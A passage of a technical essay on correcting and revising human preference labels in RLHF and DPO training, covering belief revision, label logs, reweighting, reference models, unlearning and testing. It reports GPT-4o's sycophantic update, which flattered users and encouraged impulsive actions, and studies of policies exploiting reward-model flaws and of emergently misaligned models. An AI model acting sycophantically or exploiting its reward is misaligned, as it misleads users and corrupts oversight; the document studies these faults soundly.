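| Revision, K * p | p joins, and whatever conflicts with it leaves | The rater finds the wrong year in A, so "B is better than A" replaces "A is better than B" |

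Revision can be built out of the other two operations through a formula called the Levi identity, which *Dynamics of Beliefs* mentions:

K * p = (K ÷ not-p) + p

The developer withdraws the old judgement, then adds the new one. Standard preference training only adds the new one, so one label preferring A and one preferring B leave the two with equal scores.

Withdrawing one belief can require withdrawing others. Suppose K also contains "A is better than C" and "C is better than B". Together they imply that A is better than B, so giving up that conclusion means giving up at least one of them too. Schulte's overview of the theory describes the widely held idea that such changes should be minimal. That is a good reason not to drop all three beliefs, but it doesn't settle which of the two to drop.

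A critique that wrongly gives the year as 1968 may have led to a rewrite, a preference pair and a line in a grading rubric. If the developer withdraws only the critique, the model can still learn the error from the other three. Each piece of derived data therefore needs a link back to the judgement it came from.

The AGM theory of belief revision fits preference labels only loosely. A belief set either contains a sentence or doesn't, whereas a reward model may give A a 73% chance of being preferred, and a new label changes that probability. AGM also describes the beliefs of one person. "Ana prefers A" and "Ben prefers B" don't conflict, so there may be nothing to revise. Labels also don't entail one another. A rater can prefer A to B for its tone and B to C for its accuracy without being committed to any view of A and C. But the reward model gives every answer a single score, so if it scores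 A above B and B above C, it also scores A above C.

Fermé reports in *Revising the AGM Postulates* that two of AGM's rules have drawn the most criticism from logicians. The first, "success", requires every revision to accept the new information. Applied to raters, this would mean always believing their latest judgement, even though many reversals come from chance. The second, "recovery", concerns what happens when a withdrawn belief returns, which affects how long a developer should keep old labels.

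### Replacements and exceptions

A later judgement can replace an earlier one, make an exception to it, apply newer guidelines, or respond to a model that has since improved. A developer who treats all four cases as replacements will discard good data.

In the case of the wrong year in A, the new label should replace the old one in the training set. The rater was answering the same question under the same instructions both times, and her first answer was the result of an oversight.

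Suppose a developer has 200 pairs in which raters preferred moon-landing explanations with jokes. Then a child asks about the astronauts who died in the Apollo 1 fire, and a rater rejects the answer with a joke. She hasn't changed her mind about the earlier answers, so if the developer reversed all 200 pairs, correct labels would become wrong.

The encyclopedia article *Non-Monotonic Logic* describes circumscription, a method of reasoning that handles such cases by assuming as few exceptions to a generalisation as possible. Someone who believes that mammals don't fly, and knows only that bats are mammals, will conclude that bats don't fly. On learning that bats are exceptional mammals, the person drops that conclusion but keeps the generalisation for other mammals. Similarly, a cautious developer would conclude from the rater's judgement only that jokes are wrong in answers about this fire.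 The judgement may extend to all deaths, or to all sad subjects, but the developer should check by asking the rater about a few similar prompts.

A preference pair on its own rarely needs an exception, because it already belongs to one prompt. The developer records the new judgement as another pair with a different prompt. Exceptions matter more when the developer has turned feedback into a general rule, such as a rubric line that rewards jokes for children. The rubric must then limit where that line applies.

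The prompt also has to include the fact that limits the judgement. If the rater objected to a joke because she knew the child had just lost a parent, and the prompt doesn't mention it, training will give the model two similar prompts with opposite labels. The developer can add the missing fact to the prompt or leave the pair out.

### Labels that outlive their guidelines

Suppose the first version of a project's guidelines tells raters to reward complete explanations. Six weeks later, the developer decides that answers for young children should stay under 100 words. A rater who preferred the long answer in week one and the short one in week seven has followed her instructions both times.

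Such a reversal shouldn't lower any measure of her reliability. It also shouldn't count as evidence that people like short answers, since the developer told her to choose them. The old label is out of date for training a policy under the new rule, but it remains an accurate record of what the old rule produced.

The developer usually doesn't need to relabel everything. If 800 of 10,000 pairs involve young children and an answer over the limit, relabelling only those at 50 cents each would cost $400 instead of $5,000. The developer should still check a random sample of the other 9,200, because a changed instruction can affect how raters read the rest of the page. If 100 of those pairs are relabelled under both versions and the new wording changes none of the judgements, probably fewer than 3% of the 9,200 are affected.

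None of this is possible unless each label records the version number of the instructions the rater used. The time of the judgement is a poor substitute, because raters don't all start using new instructions at once.

### Praise that turns into criticism as the learner improves

Feedback can also reverse when the standard and the instructions stay the same. A piano teacher may praise a beginner for getting through a piece with two wrong notes, then criticise the same performance a year later. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested whether people who train a computer agent change their feedback in this way in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017).

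In one experiment, people recruited online trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. After each step, the trainer moved a slider from −50 to 50, with labels ranging from a mild electric shock to praise and treats. Each trainer was told that their dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and watched it behave that way for two rounds. In the third round, every dog took the same route, which avoided the green squares but wasn't the shortest.

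| Dog's earlier behaviour | Average response to the same first step | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

Participants praised the step when it was taken by a dog that used to trample the green squares, and disapproved when the other dogs took it. Individual responses varied widely, with standard deviations of more than 20 points, and the "alright" and "good" groups didn't differ significantly.

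The researchers model such feedback with a quantity from reinforcement learning called the advantage:

advantage of an action = value of that action − average value of what the policy does now

Suppose three explanations of the moon landing are worth 0, 5 and 10 points. While the policy nearly always writes the worst one, the middle explanation has an advantage of about 5 − 0 = 5. Once the policy nearly always writes the best one, that advantage falls to about 5 − 10 = −5, even though the middle explanation is still worth 5 points.

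The model doesn't perfectly fit the dog trainers' feedback. The "alright" dog did exactly what it had been doing, so its step should have had an advantage of roughly zero, yet its trainers gave the harshest feedback on average. Perhaps they were punishing the lack of improvement.

The team's learning method, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), uses each piece of feedback directly as an estimate of the advantage:

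change in the policy = learning rate × feedback × direction that makes the action more likely

Positive feedback, however faint, always makes an action more likely. An older method called TAMER instead treats each piece of feedback as a sample of the action's fixed value. An experiment with a wheeled robot trained with TAMER showed the danger of this. Researchers used many rapid rewards to teach the robot to stay still when it saw a ball, then taught it to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When it saw both objects, it correctly stayed still. They gave it one small reward for this, and it moved forward, because the reward had lowered TAMER's estimate of the value of staying still below its estimate for moving.

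With COACH, the robot learned all five behaviours the researchers tried, each in under two minutes, although one of the researchers did the training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extends the method to tasks in Minecraft. Shah, Halpern and colleagues found in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) that COACH can behave sub-optimally even when the feedback really is an advantage. They proved that a modified version, episodic COACH, converges for that kind of feedback and two others.

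For a developer who stores feedback, ratings and thumbs-up buttons are the most exposed. A draft that earned 4 out of 5 from a rater used to a weak model might earn 2 out of 5 from the same rater after the model improves, and a regression on both scores would settle on 3. Comparisons are safer, because the average cancels:

(value of A − average) − (value of B − average) = value of A − value of B

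If a rater sees both answers side by side, the policy's current performance shouldn't affect which one she prefers. This is less true in long conversations, where the value of a reply also depends on how well the policy will continue from it.

A developer who finds that ratings have fallen over time can therefore ask the rater to compare an old answer with a new one. If the rater still ranks them as her old scores would suggest, only her baseline has moved. The developer can then use the old ratings within their own period but shouldn't combine them with later ones on a single scale. Nobody has run the dog experiment with raters of chatbot answers, who often see outputs from several models and may have little idea how good the current policy is.

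### Repairing a cycle

Suppose a rater compares three explanations of the moon landing. A is short and lively but gives the wrong year. B is short, accurate and dull. C is accurate and lively but long. She prefers A to B because it is livelier, B to C because it is shorter, and C to A because A has the year wrong.

Each answer has won once and lost once, so the Bradley-Terry model gives all three the same score. Training then keeps their relative odds the same as in the reference model, so it doesn't correct the wrong year. The two competing agents would do no better, because their game now has the structure of rock-paper-scissors, where the only stable strategy is to suggest each answer a third of the time.

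Reversing any one of the judgements breaks the cycle, but each choice puts a different answer on top:

| Judgement reversed | New order, best first |
|---|---|
| A over B | B, C, A |
| B over C | C, A, B |
| C over A | A, B, C |

All three repairs are equally small, so the choice between them can be based on her reasons but not on minimal change. She hadn't noticed the wrong year when she preferred A to B, so that is the judgement to ask her about again. If she now prefers B, the order is B, C, A.

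If the developer can't reach the annotator, withdrawing "A over B" has much the same effect in practice as reversing it. The remaining labels put B above C and C above A, so a reward model with one score per answer will still rank B above A.

She may also look again and stand by all three choices. Reversing any of them would then misrepresent her view, but separate scores for liveliness, length and accuracy would capture it. Alternatively, the developer could ask her to rank the three answers together, which forces an order but hides the conflict.

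Many cycles are less meaningful than this one because they can arise by chance. A rater who picks her usual favourite in each pair 80% of the time will produce a cycle on 16% of such triples, and one who picks at random will do so on 25%. The developer should also check whether the three labels came from one person. Suppose Ana ranks the answers A, B, C, Ben ranks them B, C, A, and Carla ranks them C, A, B. The majority then prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, by two to one each time. Each person is consistent, so asking any of them to fix the contradiction would be pointless, and the developer has to choose a voting rule instead.

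### What to write down

A correction needs more fields than an ordinary label. Here is how one might look after the rater finds the wrong year:

| Field | Example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Record number | 412 | Later records can refer to it |
| Rater | R27, a code in place of her name | Separates a change of mind from a disagreement |
| Time | 6 March, 10:42 | Shows the order of judgements |
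| Items | The prompt and the exact text of A and B | An edited answer needs a new judgement |
| Judgement | B over A | The label for training |
| Guideline version | 3 | Identifies stale labels |
| Policy version | The model that wrote the answers, and the one she was rating that week | Helps explain a shift in ratings |
| Scope | Overall quality, this prompt only | Stops a correction from spreading too far |
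| Reason | A gives 1959, but the landing was in 1969, with a source | Lets someone else check it |
| Earlier record | Replaces 118 | Takes the old label out of training |
| Approved by | R41, who checked the date | Shows who accepted the change |

The entry for the earlier record needs a number and a term for how the new judgement affects that record. "Replaces" removes the old label from training in favour of a new one, while "withdraws" removes it without a replacement. "Limits" keeps the label with a narrower scope, and "updates" marks it as stale under the new guidelines. "New baseline" keeps an old rating but stops the developer from mixing it with later ones.

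The developer never edits record 118. Instead, a program reads the whole log and builds the training set from the judgements still in force. It can also rebuild the set as it stood on any past date, so the developer can see exactly which labels a given model learned from.

An overturning judgement should start with a narrow scope. A search might find 40 other pairs in which one answer dates the landing to 1959, and raters may have preferred that answer in 25 of them. Those 25 preferences should not be reversed automatically, because the other answer might be even worse. Raters should review those pairs again with the error pointed out.

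A small project could manage with fewer fields. The reason and the earlier record are the hardest to reconstruct later, so they should be the last fields it drops.

### Who may overrule whom

Which judgement should prevail depends on which of Coyne's roles the raters have, not simply on which is newest or who is most senior. Where raters apply the developer's own policy, the person responsible for that policy can overrule them. On a question of fact, the judgement best supported by the evidence should prevail, even if most raters disagree with it.

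On matters of taste, only the rater who made a judgement can revise it. If Ben finds the lively answer childish, his label is added alongside Ana's rather than replacing it. If a panel of the public had the authority to decide how the model should behave, a developer that wants to change the panel's decision should either return the matter to the panel or record the override openly in the log.

A factual correction is awkward to record when it affects other people's preferences. Suppose that three raters chose A before a fourth noticed that A gave the wrong year. The first three wouldn't necessarily switch to B, since one of them may have seen the error and still thought A the better explanation for a 6-year-old. The developer can record the error as settled, suspend the three overall preferences, and ask those raters again with the error marked. If they have left the project, new raters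 can judge the pair.

Language models are useful for searching the log for contradictions, but they shouldn't approve replacements on their own, at least where the developer collected human judgements to get information the model didn't already have.

### Keeping superseded labels

Storing an old label takes almost no space, and it makes mistakes reversible. Similarly, AGM's recovery rule requires that someone who gives up a belief and later takes it back should end up with everything she believed before. A developer might withdraw 300 labels on suspicion that two people shared an account, then learn that they were siblings using the same computer. If the labels are still on file, the developer can easily restore them.

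Critics of the rule are also right that automatic recovery can restore records that should stay out of use. Suppose record 412 replaces 118, and the developer later withdraws 412. If 412 relied on a faulty source for the date, it may be right to restore 118. If the software had shown the rater the wrong text for answer A, both records are worthless. The developer should decide case by case whether to restore the earlier record.

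Old labels also show where the feedback goes wrong. If most replacements correct mistakes about dates, the project needs fact-checkers more than additional raters. The developer can also use pairs whose labels have changed to test whether a retrained model prefers the response that the new label favours. These pairs should be kept out of training if the test is meant to show whether the model has learned anything beyond them.

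The main risk is that someone trains on the superseded labels by accident. A colleague who copies the raw log into a spreadsheet may drop the column that shows which judgements are still in force, and outside researchers who download the log may not know that column exists. It is safest to give people the finished training set by default and require a deliberate step to reach the full log. Free-text reasons may also contain personal details. The developer can delete the reasons and still keep the judgement, its date and the number of the record that replaced it.

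## Making a trained model follow the revised judgement

*The Realignment Problem*, by Sharma, Sanyal and colleagues, points out that a trained model keeps following the old guidelines after they change. The same is true of old judgements when a developer corrects the log. Adding the new judgement to the dataset and training again seldom reverses what the model learned, because the old judgements usually outnumber the new one.

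### Nine old labels and one new one

Suppose nine raters preferred answer A, which dates the moon landing to 1959, before a tenth noticed the error and chose B. Write p for the reward model's probability that a rater prefers A, and w for the weight that the developer gives the new label:

loss = −9 log p − w log(1 − p)

The loss is lowest when p = 9/(9 + w). With the ordinary weight of 1, A still has a 90% chance of winning, a lead of 2.2 points. A weight of 9 produces a tie. For B to have a 90% chance, w/(9 + w) must equal 0.9, so the one correction needs a weight of 81.

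If the correction is wrong, a label that heavy does as much damage as 81 raters making the same mistake. It also strongly affects everything else the reward model has learned. The developer can get the same 90% by leaving the new label at 1 and cutting each old one to 1/81. The pair then has a total weight of about 1.1 instead of 90, so it changes the other scores much less.

Deleting the nine old labels pushes the reward model further towards B. With one vote for B and none for A, the loss on this pair keeps falling as the gap between their rewards widens, so the pair alone would push the predicted probability that B wins towards 1. In practice, other pairs and a short training run limit the gap. If the old labels are deleted and the new one is not added, the model's preference depends on similar pairs, which may still favour A.

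A third option is to discount every label by its age. If labels lose 5% of their weight each week, a label that is 20 weeks old has a weight of about 0.36 (0.95²⁰), and nine of them count as much as about 3.2 new ones.

| Treatment | Weight for A | Weight for B | Chance that B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the correction | 9 | 1 | 10% |
| Discount by age, with the old labels 20 weeks older | 3.2 | 1 | 24% |
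| Give the correction a weight of 9 | 9 | 9 | 50% |
| Give the correction a weight of 81 | 9 | 81 | 90% |
| Delete the old labels | 0 | 1 | Approaches 100% |

Waiting doesn't help, because the correction is discounted at the same rate as the labels it opposes, so only the gap between their dates matters. The old labels would have to be 43 weeks older than the correction for a tie, and 86 weeks older for B to reach 90%. Discounting also weakens every other old label in the dataset. A year-old judgement that is still correct keeps only 7% of its weight.

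For a single correction, changing the labels listed in the log is therefore better than applying a general rule. Automatic rules can even work against corrections. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a version of DPO that keeps comparisons at full weight when they match the model's predictions and adjusts those that don't. In simulations with randomly reversed labels, this gave the lowest error of the methods tested. But a genuine correction also conflicts with the predictions of a model trained on the old labels, so such a method might treat it as noise. A developer who uses one should exempt corrections that raters have already checked.

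### When discounting by age works

Discounting makes more sense when many preferences change at about the same time. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2024) adds it to DPO by multiplying each pair's loss by a weight that shrinks with the pair's age. They call the method non-stationary DPO and mostly used a discount factor of 0.95 per time step.

A test of non-stationary DPO on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters spread 10,000 preference pairs over 100 time steps. One reward model labelled the pairs before a certain step, and a different one labelled those after it. The test measured how accurately the trained policy predicted the second reward model's preferences on new pairs. When the switch came late and the two reward models' labels differed on nearly all the pairs, non-stationary DPO was up to about 20 percentage points more accurate than plain DPO. When the labels differed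 on 70% of pairs or fewer, the two methods were about equally accurate.

If preferences switch at step 81, only 20% of the labels reflect the new preferences, so plain DPO mostly learns the old ones. With a discount of 0.95, that 20% carries about 65% of the total weight. In the moon-landing example, the nine old labels still outweigh the single new one under the same discount.

The researchers also simulated gradual change by blending survey answers from the United States into those from Germany, Japan or Brazil. Non-stationary DPO scored above 60% and plain DPO about 55%. Simply adding the time step to the prompt hardly helped. When preferences didn't change at all, discounting did no measurable harm.

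No real person changed their mind in these experiments, and the accuracy figures measure only which of two answers the policy favours, not what it would write. In the paper's theory, the best discount also depends on how much preferences have drifted, which a developer rarely knows. A dated change of guidelines is easier to handle because the stale labels are already marked in the log.

### Why the reference model matters

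Even a perfectly corrected reward model may fail to correct the policy. The result also depends on the reference model. By the formula for the best policy, the first round of training gives:

first policy(y) is proportional to reference(y) × exp(old reward(y)/β)

Suppose the developer now trains with a new reward and keeps the original reference model. The best policy becomes:

second policy(y) is proportional to reference(y) × exp(new reward(y)/β)

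The old reward has gone, and the new one has replaced it. But many developers would use the policy they already have as the reference model for the next round. Substituting the first policy for the reference gives:

second policy(y) is proportional to first policy(y) × exp(new reward(y)/β)  
= reference(y) × exp((old reward(y) + new reward(y))/β), up to a constant

The old and new rewards add together. If they are equal and opposite, they cancel, and the policy returns to what it was before anyone gave feedback.

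Suppose β = 1 and the original reference model writes A and B equally often. The nine old labels gave A a lead of 2.2 points, so the first policy writes A 90% of the time.

| Reference model in the second round | New lead for B | How often the policy writes B instead of A |
|---|---|---|
| The original | 2.2 | 90% |
| The first policy | 2.2 | 50% |
| The first policy | 4.4 | 90% |

A lead of 4.4 points corresponds to odds of 81 to 1. This is the same number as before because the correction again has to cancel the old preference and then build an equally strong new one.

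DPO has this problem too, because its scores are relative to the reference model. If the first policy is the reference, DPO could give B a 90% chance of winning while the policy being trained writes B only half the time. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves more generally that DPO's loss can fall substantially without correcting a pair that the reference model has in the wrong order. In this example, the loss starts at 0.69 and has to drop below 0.11 before the policy writes B more often than A, so a developer watching the loss could easily stop training too soon.

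Adding rewards is useful when the second round covers something new. If the first round trained the model for accuracy and the second trains it for tone, the developer wants to keep both. When the second round reverses an earlier judgement, the original reference model is the better choice, but the developer then has to train on all the judgements still in force. Training on only the correction would discard everything else the model learned in the first round along with the error.

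### What real networks add

These formulas describe the best possible policy, which is the same wherever training starts, but the result of real training depends on the starting point. With β at 0.1 instead of 1, A's lead of 2.2 points would make the first policy about 3.5 billion times as likely to write A as B. If reinforcement learning continued from this policy, B would almost certainly never appear, so it could not earn its new reward. A 2019 forum post on agents whose rewards later prove wrong describes a concern about this kind of lasting effect. The developer can avoid it by starting from an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) or by showing the policy B directly in a preference pair.

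*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) compares starting points for the policy over four rounds of training. In each round, the current policy wrote new answers, a large reward model labelled them in place of human raters, and the researchers trained a smaller reward model and then the policy. Restarting from the supervised model each round was the most reliable method. Policies continued from the previous round learned to exploit flaws in the early reward models and never recovered, although restarted policies improved every round on the same kind of data. The penalty for diverging from the reference model had a weight of only 0.0001, so the choice of reference model can hardly explain the failure. The researchers attribute it to a loss of variety in the policy's answers. Starting partway between the old and new policies worked better than continuing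 from the latest one, but didn't fix the worst cases.

Labs have trained models in repeated rounds for years. Anthropic restarted from the supervised model in each round of its early work, as Wolf and colleagues note. In 2023, Meta collected comparisons for Llama 2 in successive batches and had newer versions of the model write the answers that raters compared. Answers from the newer model keep the reward model up to date, as Ye and Benton's repeated updates did for their grader.

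The best results in the four-round experiment came from training each reward model on the data from every round so far. The simulated rater never changed its preferences, so every old label was still correct, and the result is no reason to keep overturned labels. A developer who revises judgements should combine all the rounds but leave out the labels that the log marks as replaced or withdrawn.

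Training on a correction can also damage unrelated skills, an effect researchers call forgetting. In *RubricOpt*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that ordinary DPO on a public preference dataset lowered a small Qwen model's score on hard mathematics problems from 62.2% to 39.2%. Its score on school-level problems barely moved, from 85.9% to 84.5%, so a developer who checked only the easier test would have missed the damage.

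A model can also apply a lesson to prompts where the lesson is wrong. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) gives an example in which a model learns behaviour that is appropriate in a research setting, then carries it into a privacy-sensitive one, even though nothing was wrong with the training data. Similarly, a policy that correctly learns not to joke about the Apollo 1 fire might stop joking in every answer about space.

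Experiments on repairing deliberately damaged models have had mixed results. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026), most fine-tuning methods did little to make misaligned models safer again, and one attempt on Llama 3.1 cut the model's average usefulness score from 77.5 to 55.8. Gemma 2's usefulness stayed fairly stable. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), further training partly or fully reversed the harmful behaviour of most of the GPT-4.1 models, but the smallest model became slightly worse when the damage had come from training on code. These faults were much broader than one wrong date, but the results are a good reason not to assume that training in the opposite direction undoes earlier training.

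### Four ways to change the policy

| Method | Effect on the old lesson | Main cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain from an earlier checkpoint on the revised data | Replaces it | A full run of preference training | Losing useful training that came after the checkpoint |
| Continue training on reversed pairs | Pushes against it | A short run | Stopping halfway, or damaging other skills |
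| Unlearning | Weakens or reverses its influence | Finding the pairs responsible, then a short run | Pushing too far |
| Rollback | Removes it with everything learned since | Little or no training | Losing later improvements, or restoring older faults |

Retraining is the cleanest method for an important reversal, but few single corrections justify a full run. Reviewing nine old labels at 50 cents each costs $4.50, far less than training a large model. A developer can therefore record corrections as they arrive and apply them together in the next scheduled run. However, *The Realignment Problem* lists ambiguous guidelines, drift in how raters interpret them, and falling consistency as difficulties of large-scale relabelling.

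Continued training on reversed pairs suits a small, urgent correction. The developer should mix in pairs whose original preference still holds, so that training also reinforces the behaviour worth keeping.

Unlearning tries to remove the influence of particular training examples without starting again. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment*, object to simply deleting bad pairs and retraining, because it is expensive and because a pair that misleads the model on one prompt may help it on others. Their method has three steps:

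1. Take a bad answer and find the training pairs that best explain its high reward. The reward model represents each answer as a list of numbers, and the search adds the nearest pairs until a weighted average of them matches the bad answer as closely as possible.
2. Run the reward model's training backwards on those pairs.
3. Fine-tune the policy with the altered reward model on the prompts that produced bad answers, while penalising any change on prompts that produced good ones.

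The researchers tested unlearning on models of up to 7 billion parameters, using 500 prompts to look for bad answers. On new dialogue prompts, it raised a 1.3-billion-parameter policy's win rate against its supervised starting model from 68.0% to 78.5%, as judged by GPT-4. The improvement was larger on the prompts with bad answers than across all 500, and the researchers accept that the method may slightly harm answers that were already good.

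The second step, running the training backwards, needs care because its push on the scores grows as the model learns the new preference, whereas the push from a reversed label fades. If A leads by 2.2 points, the push against A starts at a strength of 0.1 and reaches 0.9 by the time B leads by 2.2. Nothing in the loss ends this push, so the developer has to decide when to stop. For a correction with a known replacement, a reversed label is safer. The search in the first step may be more useful than the second step, since it can find other pairs that taught the same mistake.

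### Rolling back GPT-4o

OpenAI's withdrawal of an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, shows that rollback can work quickly but leave much undone. OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

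By Sunday 27 April, the problem was clear to the company. That night it tried to reduce the harm by changing the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults.

OpenAI's early statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Its fuller account is less certain. The update had combined several changes that looked good individually, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' ratings can favour agreeable answers, so they probably made the sycophancy worse.

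OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. The release process had no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI later called the launch the wrong decision and promised to add such tests and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch.

Rollback was the right emergency measure because it didn't require OpenAI to know which change was to blame. But it also removed the update's intended improvements, such as fresher data, and OpenAI still had to fix the faulty mix of rewards before the next release. Rollback works only if the developer has kept a version from before the mistake. If a policy learned a wrong date from its first batch of labels, the only such version is the one with no preference training.

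Some methods make a change easier to adjust later. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) adds a small trainable component that keeps the outputs of both the aligned and the reference model available, so a developer can set the balance between them while the model is running. The component uses extra memory and slows the model down.

### Confining a written correction

A rater's written correction often contains more information than a preference pair can, but it doesn't state its limits. *RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024) studied instructions such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss." A model that generalizes this instruction too broadly will also remove emojis from messages to friends.

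The C3PO method starts by having GPT-4 write two sets of prompts. The correction applies to the first set but not to the second, which looks similar. A third set consists of unrelated prompts from an existing dataset. For the joke about the Apollo 1 fire, the three sets might include, respectively, "What happened to the Apollo 1 crew?", "How did Apollo 11 land?" and "Write a queue class in Python".

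The model answers every prompt as it normally would. Where the correction applies, it also rewrites its answer to follow the correction, which gives a preference pair with the rewrite as the winner. Elsewhere, its original answers become examples to imitate. The loss combines the two:

loss = DPO on prompts where the correction applies + λ₁ × imitation on unrelated prompts + λ₂ × imitation on similar prompts outside its scope

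The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set how strongly training protects the old behaviour. The researchers tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with 100 corrections, half of which they wrote themselves and half of which came from GPT-4. In the table, a higher first number means that the model followed the correction better where it applied, and a lower second number means that it changed less elsewhere:

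| Method | Follows the correction | Changes elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Correction in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| The same, after reasoning about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Imitation of the rewrites | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| The same, with original answers for other prompts | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| DPO on the rewrites alone | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 |

Putting the correction in the prompt made the model follow it best, but also caused the second-largest change in behaviour on other prompts. Plain DPO did worst on both measures. C3PO was slightly worse than prompting at making the model follow the correction, but changed its behaviour on other prompts much less. A stricter penalty, meant to preserve the model's full probability distribution on other prompts, made the model noticeably worse at following the correction.

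Stephan and colleagues also trained separate add-on weights for two corrections and added the weights together. Across ten such pairs, the model followed both corrections about as well as it had followed each alone. If this holds for more than two corrections, a developer could withdraw one by removing its weights, but the researchers didn't test that.

GPT-4 determined where each correction applied and scored most of the answers, so the results show how well the method followed the scope GPT-4 assigned, which may differ from what the rater meant. She should check a few of the generated prompts and move any that are in the wrong set. The part of the loss that protects existing behaviour also preserves old mistakes. If the model also gives the wrong year for Apollo 11, training it to imitate its own answers on similar prompts will reinforce the error.

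### Editing what the model inferred

Sometimes the rater's choice was right, but the model learned the wrong preference from it. For example, a rater may choose a film for its humour, and the model may learn that she likes car chases. Reversing her choice would be wrong, and adding more choices is a slow way to correct the error.

*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) lets people directly correct the conclusions a system draws from their choices. A language model first lists reasons for choosing between options and condenses them into about ten qualities, such as emotional depth or action intensity. The system links each quality to a direction in the numbers that represent the options. After each choice, it shows the person three inferences in plain words, for example that they love highly emotional films. Some participants could keep or remove each inference, while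 others could change its strength on a five-level scale.

The edits form a profile, and the system fits the person's preferences to both her choices and this profile:

loss = loss on choices + (λ/2) × (size of the preferences)² + (μ/2) × (distance from the edited profile)²

The middle term discourages extreme preferences, and μ sets how strongly the edits count. In two experiments, each participant made 20 choices, and the researchers tested how well the fitted preferences predicted choices held back from the fitting:

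| Change | 450 people, moral dilemmas | 449 people, films |
|---|---|---|
| Using the named qualities instead of random directions | +8.1 points | +6.8 points |
| Adding keep-or-remove edits | +4.5 points | −0.7 points, no clear effect |
| Adding edits on the five-level scale | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

Most of the benefit came from restricting the model to sensible explanations, before anyone edited anything. The edits helped most when the system had seen few choices. Their advantage faded as choices accumulated, because in the formula the loss on choices grows with every new choice while the weight of the profile stays the same. Hundreds of choices could eventually outweigh a person's own correction, much as nine old labels outweigh one new one. An edit meant to be final would need a stronger or permanent constraint.

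People preferred the edited profiles in every condition, even for films with keep-or-remove edits, where accuracy didn't improve. A rater's satisfaction with a revised profile is therefore poor evidence that it is accurate. Wojtowicz and colleagues also fitted small models of individual taste and didn't use them to train a policy. The approach could still help a developer check what a reward model has learned from a set of labels before using the model.

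RubricOpt instead revises written criteria, without human raters. Chen and colleagues include a rubric with the prompt during DPO, show it less often as training proceeds, and remove it for testing. They then use the policy to analyze its own failures and propose changes to the rubric, and a program rejects edits that lack evidence or alter the original meaning too much.

In the main test, the policy found that its rubric's clause on factual claims was vague about "common knowledge" and changed it to ask for "explicitly sourced common knowledge". The researchers then continued training two copies of the same 4-billion-parameter policy, one with the old rubric and one with the new. Everything else was the same:

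| Benchmark | Before | More training, old rubric | More training, new rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (reasoning) | 14.96 | 18.05 | 17.80 |
| MATH-Hard | 64.18 | 63.82 | 63.72 |
| MT-Bench (conversation) | 6.93 | 6.42 | 6.83 |
| Arena-Hard (difficult requests) | 53.0 | 54.6 | 54.5 |
| WildBench (real users' tasks) | 3.73 | 3.78 | 3.84 |

The new wording limited a decline in conversation quality and slightly raised the WildBench score, but it made little difference to the other three benchmarks or slightly lowered their scores. The policy also had feedback on some of the test items when it proposed the edit. None of these benchmarks specifically measures whether factual claims have a source.

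The reasoning score rose from 14.96 to 17.80 with the edited rubric, but more training with the unchanged rubric did slightly better. This comparison is the most useful part of the experiment for a developer, because without it the edit would have looked like a success. The experiment did not change any preference labels. A better rubric can change what the policy learns from a pair, but not which answer is labelled as preferred, so a developer who needs to overturn a judgement still has to change the label.

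### Testing the revision

A falling loss or a higher score for B doesn't show that the policy has changed its answers. The developer has to generate new answers and read them. The three sets of prompts in RLVF suggest how to choose the tests, with paraphrases added to check that the policy has learned more than one sentence:

| Test | Example for the moon-landing correction | What a failure suggests |
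|---|---|---|
| The corrected case | "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old" | The old labels or the reference model still dominate |
| Paraphrases | "When did people first walk on the moon?" | The policy has learned the correction for one wording only |
| Just outside the scope | "When did a spacecraft first hit the moon?" | The correction has spread too far |
| Unrelated behaviour | Mathematics, coding, refusals and tone | Training has damaged something else |

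The third question is a useful test because its correct answer is 1959, the year the Soviet probe Luna 2 crashed into the moon. A policy that has learned to replace 1959 with 1969 everywhere will get it wrong.

For the first two tests, the developer should sample many answers, since a policy that gives the wrong year one time in ten will often pass a single check. If none of 100 answers contains the error, the true rate is probably below 3%. The answers should also contain the right year, because a policy that leaves out the date would pass a test that checks only for 1959. If the correction concerned taste, people should compare the old and new answers without knowing which is which.

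The developer should run all four tests on the old policy, the revised policy and, if resources allow, a copy given the same amount of further training without the correction. The test prompts must stay out of the training data. Small differences in unrelated behaviour may be due to chance. With 1,000 questions and a score near 80%, two equally good policies will often differ by a point or two. The tests should include both easy and hard tasks, and time for people to use the model freely, since GPT-4o's testers noticed something that did not show up in its scores.

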